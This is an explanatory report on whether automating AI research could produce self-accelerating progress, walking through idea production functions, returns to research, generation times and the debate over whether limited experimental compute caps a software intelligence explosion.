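# Does scaling AI improve the search for new ideas, and do those ideas speed up scaling?

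## How computing power, data and ideas produce AI progress

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its output fits the data. Developers can improve a system by putting more computing power ("compute") and data into existing methods, or by finding better methods. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the first route with two early language models from OpenAI. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. They call the second route software, which they define broadly as everything except the hardware: the structure of the network, the training procedure, ways of getting good data, and the prompts and tools used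 with a finished model.

More compute might make better methods easier to find, and better methods might make further scaling cheaper and faster. If this feedback loop were strong enough, AI progress would keep speeding up even if nobody bought more chips or hired more researchers.

### Three uses of compute, and what data adds

An AI company divides its chips among several jobs, and arguments about feedback go wrong when they slide from one job to another.

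Training compute is used for the run that produces a model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas rather than to train the released model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) and some other papers call it "research compute". According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), before the final run begins, a company runs experiments at various sizes, generates synthetic data, checks which ideas work, and trains models that it never releases.

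Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models. Most people encounter it when they use a chatbot, but the same chips can run copies of a model that write research code or plan experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes only this kind of compute in its equations, because it determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Tadepalli acknowledges that the equations therefore cannot be used to determine whether a shortage of training or experimental compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

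At any given moment, the jobs compete for chips. A company with 1,000 chips that commits 600 to a training run has 400 left for experiments, customers and automated researchers. Over time, the jobs can also help one another, since a larger training run may produce a model that does better research.

Data is a separate input. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress has relied heavily on internet text and demonstrations by human experts. The stock of internet text grows slowly, and experts may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having the model attempt problems and learn from whether it succeeds, which turns inference compute into training data. This method depends on quick and reliable checking. A computer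 can test a program in seconds, but checking an answer in biology may require a laboratory experiment, which gives slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. For example, if training a model to pass a certain exam took 300 units of compute last year, and better methods mean it now needs only 100, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

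The company could keep the saving, but it will more likely use 300 units again and get a model that would have needed 900 units with the old methods. Its effective compute is then 900 units. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is 1 for the old methods and 3 for the new ones. If the company also doubles its training compute to 600 units, its effective compute rises to 1,800 units.

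Hernandez and Brown (2020) used an early version of effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They compared the computing power needed to train a 2018 model with the amount needed to reach the same level by scaling up 2012 methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its core input because it combines hardware and methods in one number.

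*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute limits in regulation, points out that any estimate of how much compute new methods save depends on the chosen measure of performance. A change that triples efficiency at predicting text may do much less for solving physics problems.

The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. But some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the size of the training run. For example, a new method might reduce the compute needed to train a small model by a tenth and a very large model by three quarters, so no single value of algorithmic efficiency would describe it.

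Some advances in AI are hard to measure as savings in compute. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation and adding an easy-to-use interface. They call such changes capability improvements, as opposed to efficiency improvements, but acknowledge that the distinction is fuzzy, since a company can usually use the compute saved by more efficient training to train a larger and more capable model.

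Chan and colleagues separate the compute needed to train a system from the compute needed to run it. Developers can build a more capable automated researcher if training takes less compute, and can run more of them if running each one takes less. Unless stated otherwise, algorithmic efficiency here means efficiency in training.

### The idea production function

Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly one quantity affects another. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If 1 per cent more research effort raises yearly discoveries by 0.5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. When the relationship is a power function, Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a. Doubling the effort at an elasticity of 0.5 then multiplies yearly discoveries by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

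An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from research inputs and the stock of past discoveries. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard form in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount, economists have since applied it to particular technologies, such as computer hardware and medicine. For AI it reads:

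dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant θ sets the general productivity of research and makes the units match. R is research effort, which can include human researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to effort. Most authors put it at or below one because of what economists call stepping on toes. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, a company has to quadruple its effort to double its pace.

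The last term, A^(1−β), carries the influence of past discoveries. It is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β were zero, a research team of constant size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and the same team's percentage improvement shrinks as efficiency rises. For example, if β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the original growth rate once efficiency has risen fourfold. Restoring the original rate would then take four times the effort if λ is also 0.5. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage improvement falls as the total grows.

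The return to research, r = λ/β, is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in research effort. It follows from the second equation. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if R^λ · A^(−β) stays constant, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, and research effort that grows by 10 per cent a year sustains efficiency growth of about 15 per cent a year. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, r is 0.5, and the same growth in effort sustains only about 5 per cent.

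Eth and Davidson define r more intuitively, as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The two definitions agree when effort grows at a steady exponential rate, because the total then grows at the same rate.

Figures for r are comparable across papers only if R includes the same inputs. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what happens while the stock of chips stays roughly constant, and they point out that this gives a lower r. If labour accounts for half of the response to research effort, a return of 1.2 to all inputs together is a return of only 0.6 to labour alone. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, so Ord's values can't be compared directly with the others.

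### From scale to ideas, and back again

The claim that scaling and ideas reinforce each other has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, scale improves the search for ideas, so a company with more compute and data finds more or better improvements than it would have without them. In the strong form, these gains feed back enough to speed up progress.

The weak form can hold even if the strong form fails. Feedback is common in technology. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But feedback accelerates progress only if it more than offsets the growing difficulty of the work. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the general condition, which is that output must more than double when accumulated inputs double. In the simplest case, where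 AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, this means r must be above one.

The mathematician I. J. Good skipped this step in a well-known 1965 passage that Ord quotes. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow if returns diminish or some necessary input runs short. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. This excludes a one-time jump, which might happen if a company replaced its researchers with a much larger automated workforce and progress sped up at first but then slowed.

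How would scale help the search in the first place? There are four main channels.

- **More experiments.** A team with more chips can try more ideas at once and can test the promising ones in larger runs before it commits to a final one.
- **More capable AI researchers.** Training compute produces better models, and inference compute runs more copies of them. Numbers and ability are not interchangeable. Tadepalli asks whether any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models, and finds the idea implausible. If that is right, a more capable model can open up research tasks that no quantity of weaker copies could manage.
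- **Effects visible only in large runs.** Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describe improvements that reduce a language model's prediction error by more, relative to older methods, at larger quantities of compute. A team confined to small runs might test such a method, see almost nothing and drop it. This channel also counts against rapid feedback on a fixed stock of chips. As an article from Epoch AI argues, a software-only explosion becomes less likely if the most important advances need a great deal of compute to show that they work.
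- **New data.** Larger and better models can generate training material that did not exist before. Learning from one's own successful attempts is a method that needs some successes to start with, so it may become useful only after earlier scaling has made the model good enough.

The effects feed back into scaling in two ways. First, better methods let a company do more with the same compute. In the invented example, 300 units now do the work of 900, and the company can put the gain toward training a stronger model to use in its research. This requires no new hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, a company can put improved AI systems back into its research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

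On the other path, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop for a whole economy and for a single company, and they observe that it can run without any new research ideas, because a richer company can afford a larger training run. Investors also fund much of AI companies' spending because they expect future revenue. Davidson and colleagues consider two related loops in which AI designs better chips or, with the help of robots, builds more of them. Both would increase the compute available to later models, but they depend on physical production, so they would probably take longer to have an effect than a change in software.

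Researchers can agree on all of these connections and still disagree about their strength. One view is that once AI systems do the research, better software enlarges the automated workforce faster than ideas get harder to find, so the feedback can sustain itself. Another is that testing ideas requires chips, so the compute available for experiments limits progress however many automated researchers a company can run. A third is that the growing difficulty of finding ideas and slow research steps, such as months-long training runs, hold progress back even where researchers and chips are plentiful.

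## The view that the feedback can sustain itself

The idea that AI could keep speeding up its own improvement is almost as old as AI research itself.

### Good and Yudkowsky

Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), quotes a 1959 passage in which Good wrote that once somebody had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could put it to work on its successor. Good also suspected that there would be little warning, because no such machine would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. That guess has not held up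 well, since in March 2025 Eth and Davidson listed AI tools that already wrote code and generated training data for AI companies while people still ran the research.

Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine is than the last, and how much more work the next one takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the missing quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The investment is more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which yield cognitive labour. The return is the larger, faster or better-designed minds that this labour produces. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in an AI researcher lets it make its successor 12 per cent better. If that ratio holds, the next gain is 14.4 per cent, and the gains keep growing. If the same improvement makes the successor only 8 per cent better, the next gain is 6.4 per cent, and the gains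 shrink towards zero.

Yudkowsky reviewed evidence from human evolution, computer chips and chess programs, and the disputes over how to interpret it. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on investment, which would commit it to assumptions that the historical record could refute. The return to research, r, is a simple version of such a curve.

### Eth and Davidson's argument

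Eth and Davidson consider a scenario in which AI systems can do every task in AI software research and the stock of chips stays constant from then on. If progress then keeps accelerating, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

The first effect is a jump in the number of researchers. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that this would probably mean hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. Each copy may do less work than a human researcher. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to reduce this disadvantage soon after full automation.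 They suggest, as a rough figure, that the larger workforce might cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two.

That jump happens once. Further acceleration requires the workforce to keep growing, and on a fixed stock of chips only better software can do that, by letting the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it raises the AI workforce's output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. So in this argument A is the amount of research work that a given set of chips can do, which is broader than training efficiency.

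Improvements also become harder to find, which works against this growth. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency. After those two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce is growing, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

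If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and an endless series of them would fit into eight months. When each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant because the workforce has also doubled. This is the case r = 1. Progress accelerates if r is higher and slows if it is lower.

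Eth and Davidson's best guess was that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed supply of chips for experiments. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" under their assumptions, but that nobody could be confident either way.

Their case also needs r to stay above 1 for some time. Once software reached the physical limits of what a given set of chips can do, more research would not help and r would be zero. Eth and Davidson give two reasons to think that those limits lie well above the first fully automated researchers. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible. And developers will probably train these systems with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more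 efficient. These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but neither shows how fast r would fall along the way, and it could drop below 1 long before software came near any physical limit.

### How quickly progress would speed up

The idea production function gives the pace as well as the threshold. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute c, research effort is R = cA. Shah and colleagues substitute this into the function and get:

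dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1, the exponent on A is above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, so A rises faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. Shah and colleagues point out that leaving out the compute that experiments need makes the equation overstate growth, while holding the number of chips constant makes it understate growth, because companies would probably keep adding more. They consider hyperbolic growth plausible enough that developers should prepare for it.

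The equation also implies that A grows at a proportional rate of θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With illustrative values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.6 and the third 5.2. Because the times shrink by a constant proportion, even an infinite number of them has a finite sum, which is about 15 times the first doubling time, or seven and a half years here. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and the factor is about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last and progress slows.

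When r is just above the threshold, growth accelerates slowly. With r at 1.2, the doubling time halves after ten doublings, when A has risen about a thousandfold. That rise takes 45 months, compared with 60 months at a constant pace and 84 months with r at 0.8. After two years, A would have grown about 23-fold in the accelerating case, 16-fold at a constant pace and 12-fold in the slowing case. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency are rough, so an observer might well be unable to tell which case they were in.

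Higher returns produce much faster acceleration. In one of Eth and Davidson's scenarios, which corresponds to an r of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Their calculation ignores the stepping-on-toes effect, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. The rate of acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β, so it can differ between two cases with the same r. If r were still 3 but λ were 0.5, each doubling would take 79 per cent as long as the last.

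The threshold at r = 1 is decisive for the long run, but it is a poor guide to how disruptive the first year would be, because the starting pace matters too. Suppose the jump in the workforce has already cut the first doubling to one month. A thousandfold improvement then takes about seven and a half months with r at 1.2, and about 14 months with r at 0.8. Both would be extraordinary, although only the first is an explosion. Eth and Davidson similarly say that with r at 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year before the slowdown became severe. They compare this very roughly with the yearly improvement of frontier AI from software, hardware and spending combined.

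### Adding hardware and revenue

Assuming a fixed stock of chips helps isolate the effect of software, but it leaves out two of the loops through which AI progress could feed itself. Davidson, the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, and colleagues (2026) model both in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The technological loop runs through an "innovation network", in which progress in one research sector makes research in other sectors more productive. AI software and chip design, for example, can each speed up research in the other. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

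A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why feedback loops that are too weak separately may be strong enough together. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that progress in either increases the amount of AI labour proportionally. The returns then add up, and growth accelerates if their sum is above 1. Returns of 0.7 in software and 0.4 in chips would each be too low alone, but together they make 1.1.

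Partial automation can also contribute. If AI does only 5 per cent of the research on chips, a rough way to allow for this is to multiply the hardware return by 0.05. Hardware returns have been high. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, which they say may be somewhat too high. Five per cent of 5 is 0.25, so software would need a return of only 0.75 instead of 1.

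Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to past trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI had fully automated software research and 5 per cent of work in the other sectors. Growth reached a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations gave an infinite value. They also examined bottlenecks, which are tasks that hold back overall progress because work on other tasks cannot make up for them. Bottlenecks did not overturn the result as long as automation spread to further tasks quickly enough.

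This extends the case for self-sustaining growth, because AI progress helps to improve the chips and pay for them, so computing power no longer has to come from outside. But the six years apply only to a world in which software research needs no human work, so they are not a forecast of when an explosion might happen. The answer to bottlenecks is also conditional. Someone who expects the last few tasks in chip manufacturing or laboratory work to still need human work for decades can accept the mathematics and reject the conclusion.

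### The time it takes to go around the loop

In all these equations the feedback is continuous, so every gain goes back into research immediately. Ord objects that real feedback comes in steps. A better training method doesn't produce better researchers until a company has trained a model with it, and a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes what growth is possible.

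If every trip takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity, however large the gains are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. If the trips take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to two months and the condition holds. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and the condition fails, even though the trips keep getting shorter. Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in A add up to infinity.

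Shrinking doubling times do not lead to a singularity unless generation times shrink too. If every trip around the feedback loop takes six months but each multiplies A by more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential, but there is no singularity. Ord thinks this is the more likely form of explosive growth. In the standard equation, by contrast, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

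The table shows how much this matters in the earlier example, where λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. It compares the continuous version with two others. In the first, each doubling is one trip around the loop, and no trip can take less than three months. In the second, every trip takes six months and can produce more than one doubling, but the AI workforce switches to the improved software only at the end of each trip.

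| Time since the start | Continuous feedback | One doubling per trip, at least three months each | Six months per trip, with growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23-fold | 23-fold | 12-fold |
| 4 years | 2,150-fold | 2,150-fold | 280-fold |
| 6 years | 12 million-fold | 550,000-fold | 18,000-fold |
| 7.5 years | infinite | 35 million-fold | 1.3 million-fold |

A three-month minimum has no effect for almost four years, because each doubling still takes longer than that. Afterwards, efficiency doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. This is very fast, but the self-sustaining acceleration has ended. A six-month minimum would have prevented any acceleration from the start. If each trip always takes six months but the gain per trip can grow, progress lags from the beginning but keeps accelerating. By the end, each trip multiplies efficiency by almost five. The dividing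 line in this version is still r = 1, because the gain per trip would shrink if r were lower.

So Ord's objection rules out the infinity in the example, but growth could still be enormous. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and he treats a singularity as a sign that some neglected limit must take over before the singularity's date. It remains unclear how far generation times can fall and how much improvement fits into one trip around the feedback loop.

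Eth and Davidson had already considered the first of these. If training a new system takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to cut the training time to a third and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective compute. They argue that if each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training times could eventually approach zero, so long runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But approaching zero is not enough to produce a singularity, since Ord's second series also approaches zero and doesn't produce one. Ord also expects training times to reach some floor.

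Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software tools around it, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the training of the next model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. This is a problem for the broader argument about hardware, where returns are high but delays are among the longest.

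Ord finds it quite plausible that each trip around the loop would improve A by a fixed proportion while generation times fell toward a minimum. An explosion might then begin as exponential progress at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened the loop. As generation times neared their minimum, progress would become a much faster exponential, then level off as the room for improvement ran out. Measuring r along the way would not show how far the acceleration will go, because a singularity depends on returns and generation times at levels of capability that nobody has reached yet.

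Ord also does not regard growth without a singularity as safe. If automation only made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

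## The view that computing power for experiments sets the pace

In the simplest equation for a software explosion, research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes chips. If a company's AI workforce grows tenfold and its stock of chips stays the same, it has ten times as many ideas to test on the same chips.

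Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes a scenario in which cognitive labour alone drives efficiency, although it acknowledges that experiments probably play a big role too. Sceptics of a software explosion accept that better researchers could waste fewer experiments, but they expect these savings to run out. After that, each advance takes more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

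### How far extra researchers go on a fixed stock of chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it reads:

R = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, as in the idea production function. K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the example below, both inputs start at 1 and have weights of 0.5, so R also starts at 1. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays at 1.

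If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). This is like a project that takes half a month of thinking followed by half a month of computation. Ten times the labour cuts the thinking to 0.05 months, so the project takes 0.55 months and research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Unlimited labour would still leave half a month of computation, so research could go at most twice as fast.

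If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^0.5 · L^0.5. Ten times the labour multiplies R by about 3.2 (10^0.5), and R can keep rising without limit as labour grows. If σ is 0, R equals whichever input is smaller, so extra labour adds nothing once L exceeds K.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
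| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

Elasticities of 0.7 and 2 give results that differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 50,000 with a million times the labour. So we can learn little from modest changes in the workforce about what would happen in an explosion. When σ is below 1, the ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling the chips doubles it.

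The weights on compute and labour matter too. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If σ is 1 and effort translates fully into progress, this implies a weight of about 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on labour. Ten times the labour on the same chips would then only double the pace. If that guess is right, labour matters less than equal weights suggest, even without a ceiling.

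Whitfill and Wu put this function into the idea production function to find when a software explosion can happen. They hold experimental compute constant and let AI labour grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that the return to research, r, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. Eth and Davidson made the same adjustment when they halved their range for r to allow for a fixed supply of chips.

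If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then also produce an explosion.

### Davidson's replies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson sets out the compute objection and answers it. The version Davidson takes most seriously came from researchers at Epoch AI. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity σ for AI research, so they used 0.7 as an example, taken from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 work on US manufacturing. They argued that even this value would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates Davidson knows of correspond to elasticities between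 about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap progress at about 2 to 100 times its current pace.

Davidson first questions whether such numbers are any guide to AI. Elasticities are hard to estimate even in manufacturing. The ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the studies, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also tend to cover short periods. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they get in one another's way at first, but over time the factory can reorganise to make use of them. Charles Jones has suggested that this is why σ seems to be close to 1 in the long run. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

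These are good reasons to give the manufacturing estimates little weight, but they don't show that σ is high in AI research. Economies have had decades to develop new ways of producing things, but finding a way to do AI research with less compute may itself require many experiments.

Davidson also notes that the economic studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. But in the production function, greater ability means a larger L, and the ceiling applies however large L becomes. Greater ability can raise the ceiling only if it lets researchers get more out of each unit of compute.

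More capable researchers could raise the ceiling by designing more informative tests, stopping unpromising runs early and making the code run faster. Halving the compute needed for each finding has the same effect as doubling K, so the ceiling doubles. This reply holds, but its strength depends on how long the savings continue, because a one-time tenfold saving raises the ceiling tenfold and no further.

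Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, because each one needs half the computing power. If he is right, the number of useful experiments can keep growing while the number of chips stays fixed. Efficiency then multiplies both inputs, and because the function has constant returns to scale, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is again r above 1.

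A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for experiments and another 1,000 for its final run. It can run 100 experiments at 1 per cent of the final run's size. If its methods become ten times more efficient, it will probably still use 1,000 units for the final run and get a much better model. An experiment at 1 per cent of that size still takes 10 units, so the company can still run only 100.

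Davidson has two answers to this. First, researchers might be able to learn what they need from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the largest run's compute. This works only if improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, which Epoch AI describes as a key crux. Improvements that depend on scale may not show up in small runs. Second, training runs had grown faster than the supply of compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

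The second answer is weak. In the forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one participant noted that a company that raises its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model can still run 500 experiments at 0.1 per cent of full scale with half its training compute. Davidson thought training runs had grown faster than companies' supplies of compute, but was not confident. A larger research workforce could also have made up for a shortage of experiments.

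Another reply is that companies can improve AI without compute-heavy experiments, for example by building better tools around a finished model or by using models to generate training data, and that they need only one such route to work. This is possible, but generating data takes inference compute and, as Ord argues, the gains from better tools may soon run out. The last reply is that the proposed ceilings on the speed-up are implausibly low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible.

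In the same forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives an argument for high substitutability that depends less on such judgements. Compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in the 13 years since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, while human labour in frontier research had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had been in balance at the start, labour would by now be so scarce that doubling compute would raise research effort by less than 0.01 per cent. Companies would then have little reason to buy more chips for research, but they keep buying them.

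Someone who believes in a low elasticity could reply that compute was so scarce in AlexNet's day that extra researchers would have achieved almost nothing. Greenblatt doubts this, but considers it somewhat plausible that the function is asymmetric, so that more compute always helps while the gain from more labour eventually reaches a limit.

Davidson accepted Greenblatt's argument against the simple function, but thought it weaker if the second input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown by orders of magnitude. He guessed that labour had grown only about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. With σ around 0.7, that growth would make experiments scarcer without making further labour useless.

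Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company would probably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of speed and ability stopped at exactly the level of today's human researchers. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not decisive, because a sceptic could say that the company would already have more compute than its staff could use.

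Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore probably not block a software explosion in its early stages. The exact value still matters early on, since a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if it is 0.83, as the table shows. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

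### Estimating the elasticity from what companies buy

Greenblatt compares the growth of compute with the growth of labour, but prices have changed too. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so companies would buy more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. Estimating σ requires measuring how strongly the ratio of compute to researchers responds to their relative price.

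Whitfill and Wu tried this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company chooses the cheapest combination of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. The production function then implies:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here H is the number of human staff, w is their wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff. If σ is 1, the company buys ten times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of the budget stays the same. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 3.2 times as much, so compute's share falls. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much, and the share rises. On a plot of compute per employee against w/p, with both axes logarithmic, the slope is σ.

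The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Companies increased their compute per employee much faster than compute became cheaper, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. On this estimate, limited compute would not prevent a software explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that allows for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. This reverses the price trend. If chips become ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times as much. In the data, near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to staff, but companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to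 them, as companies usually do when they can't easily replace an input whose price has risen. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more near-frontier experiments.

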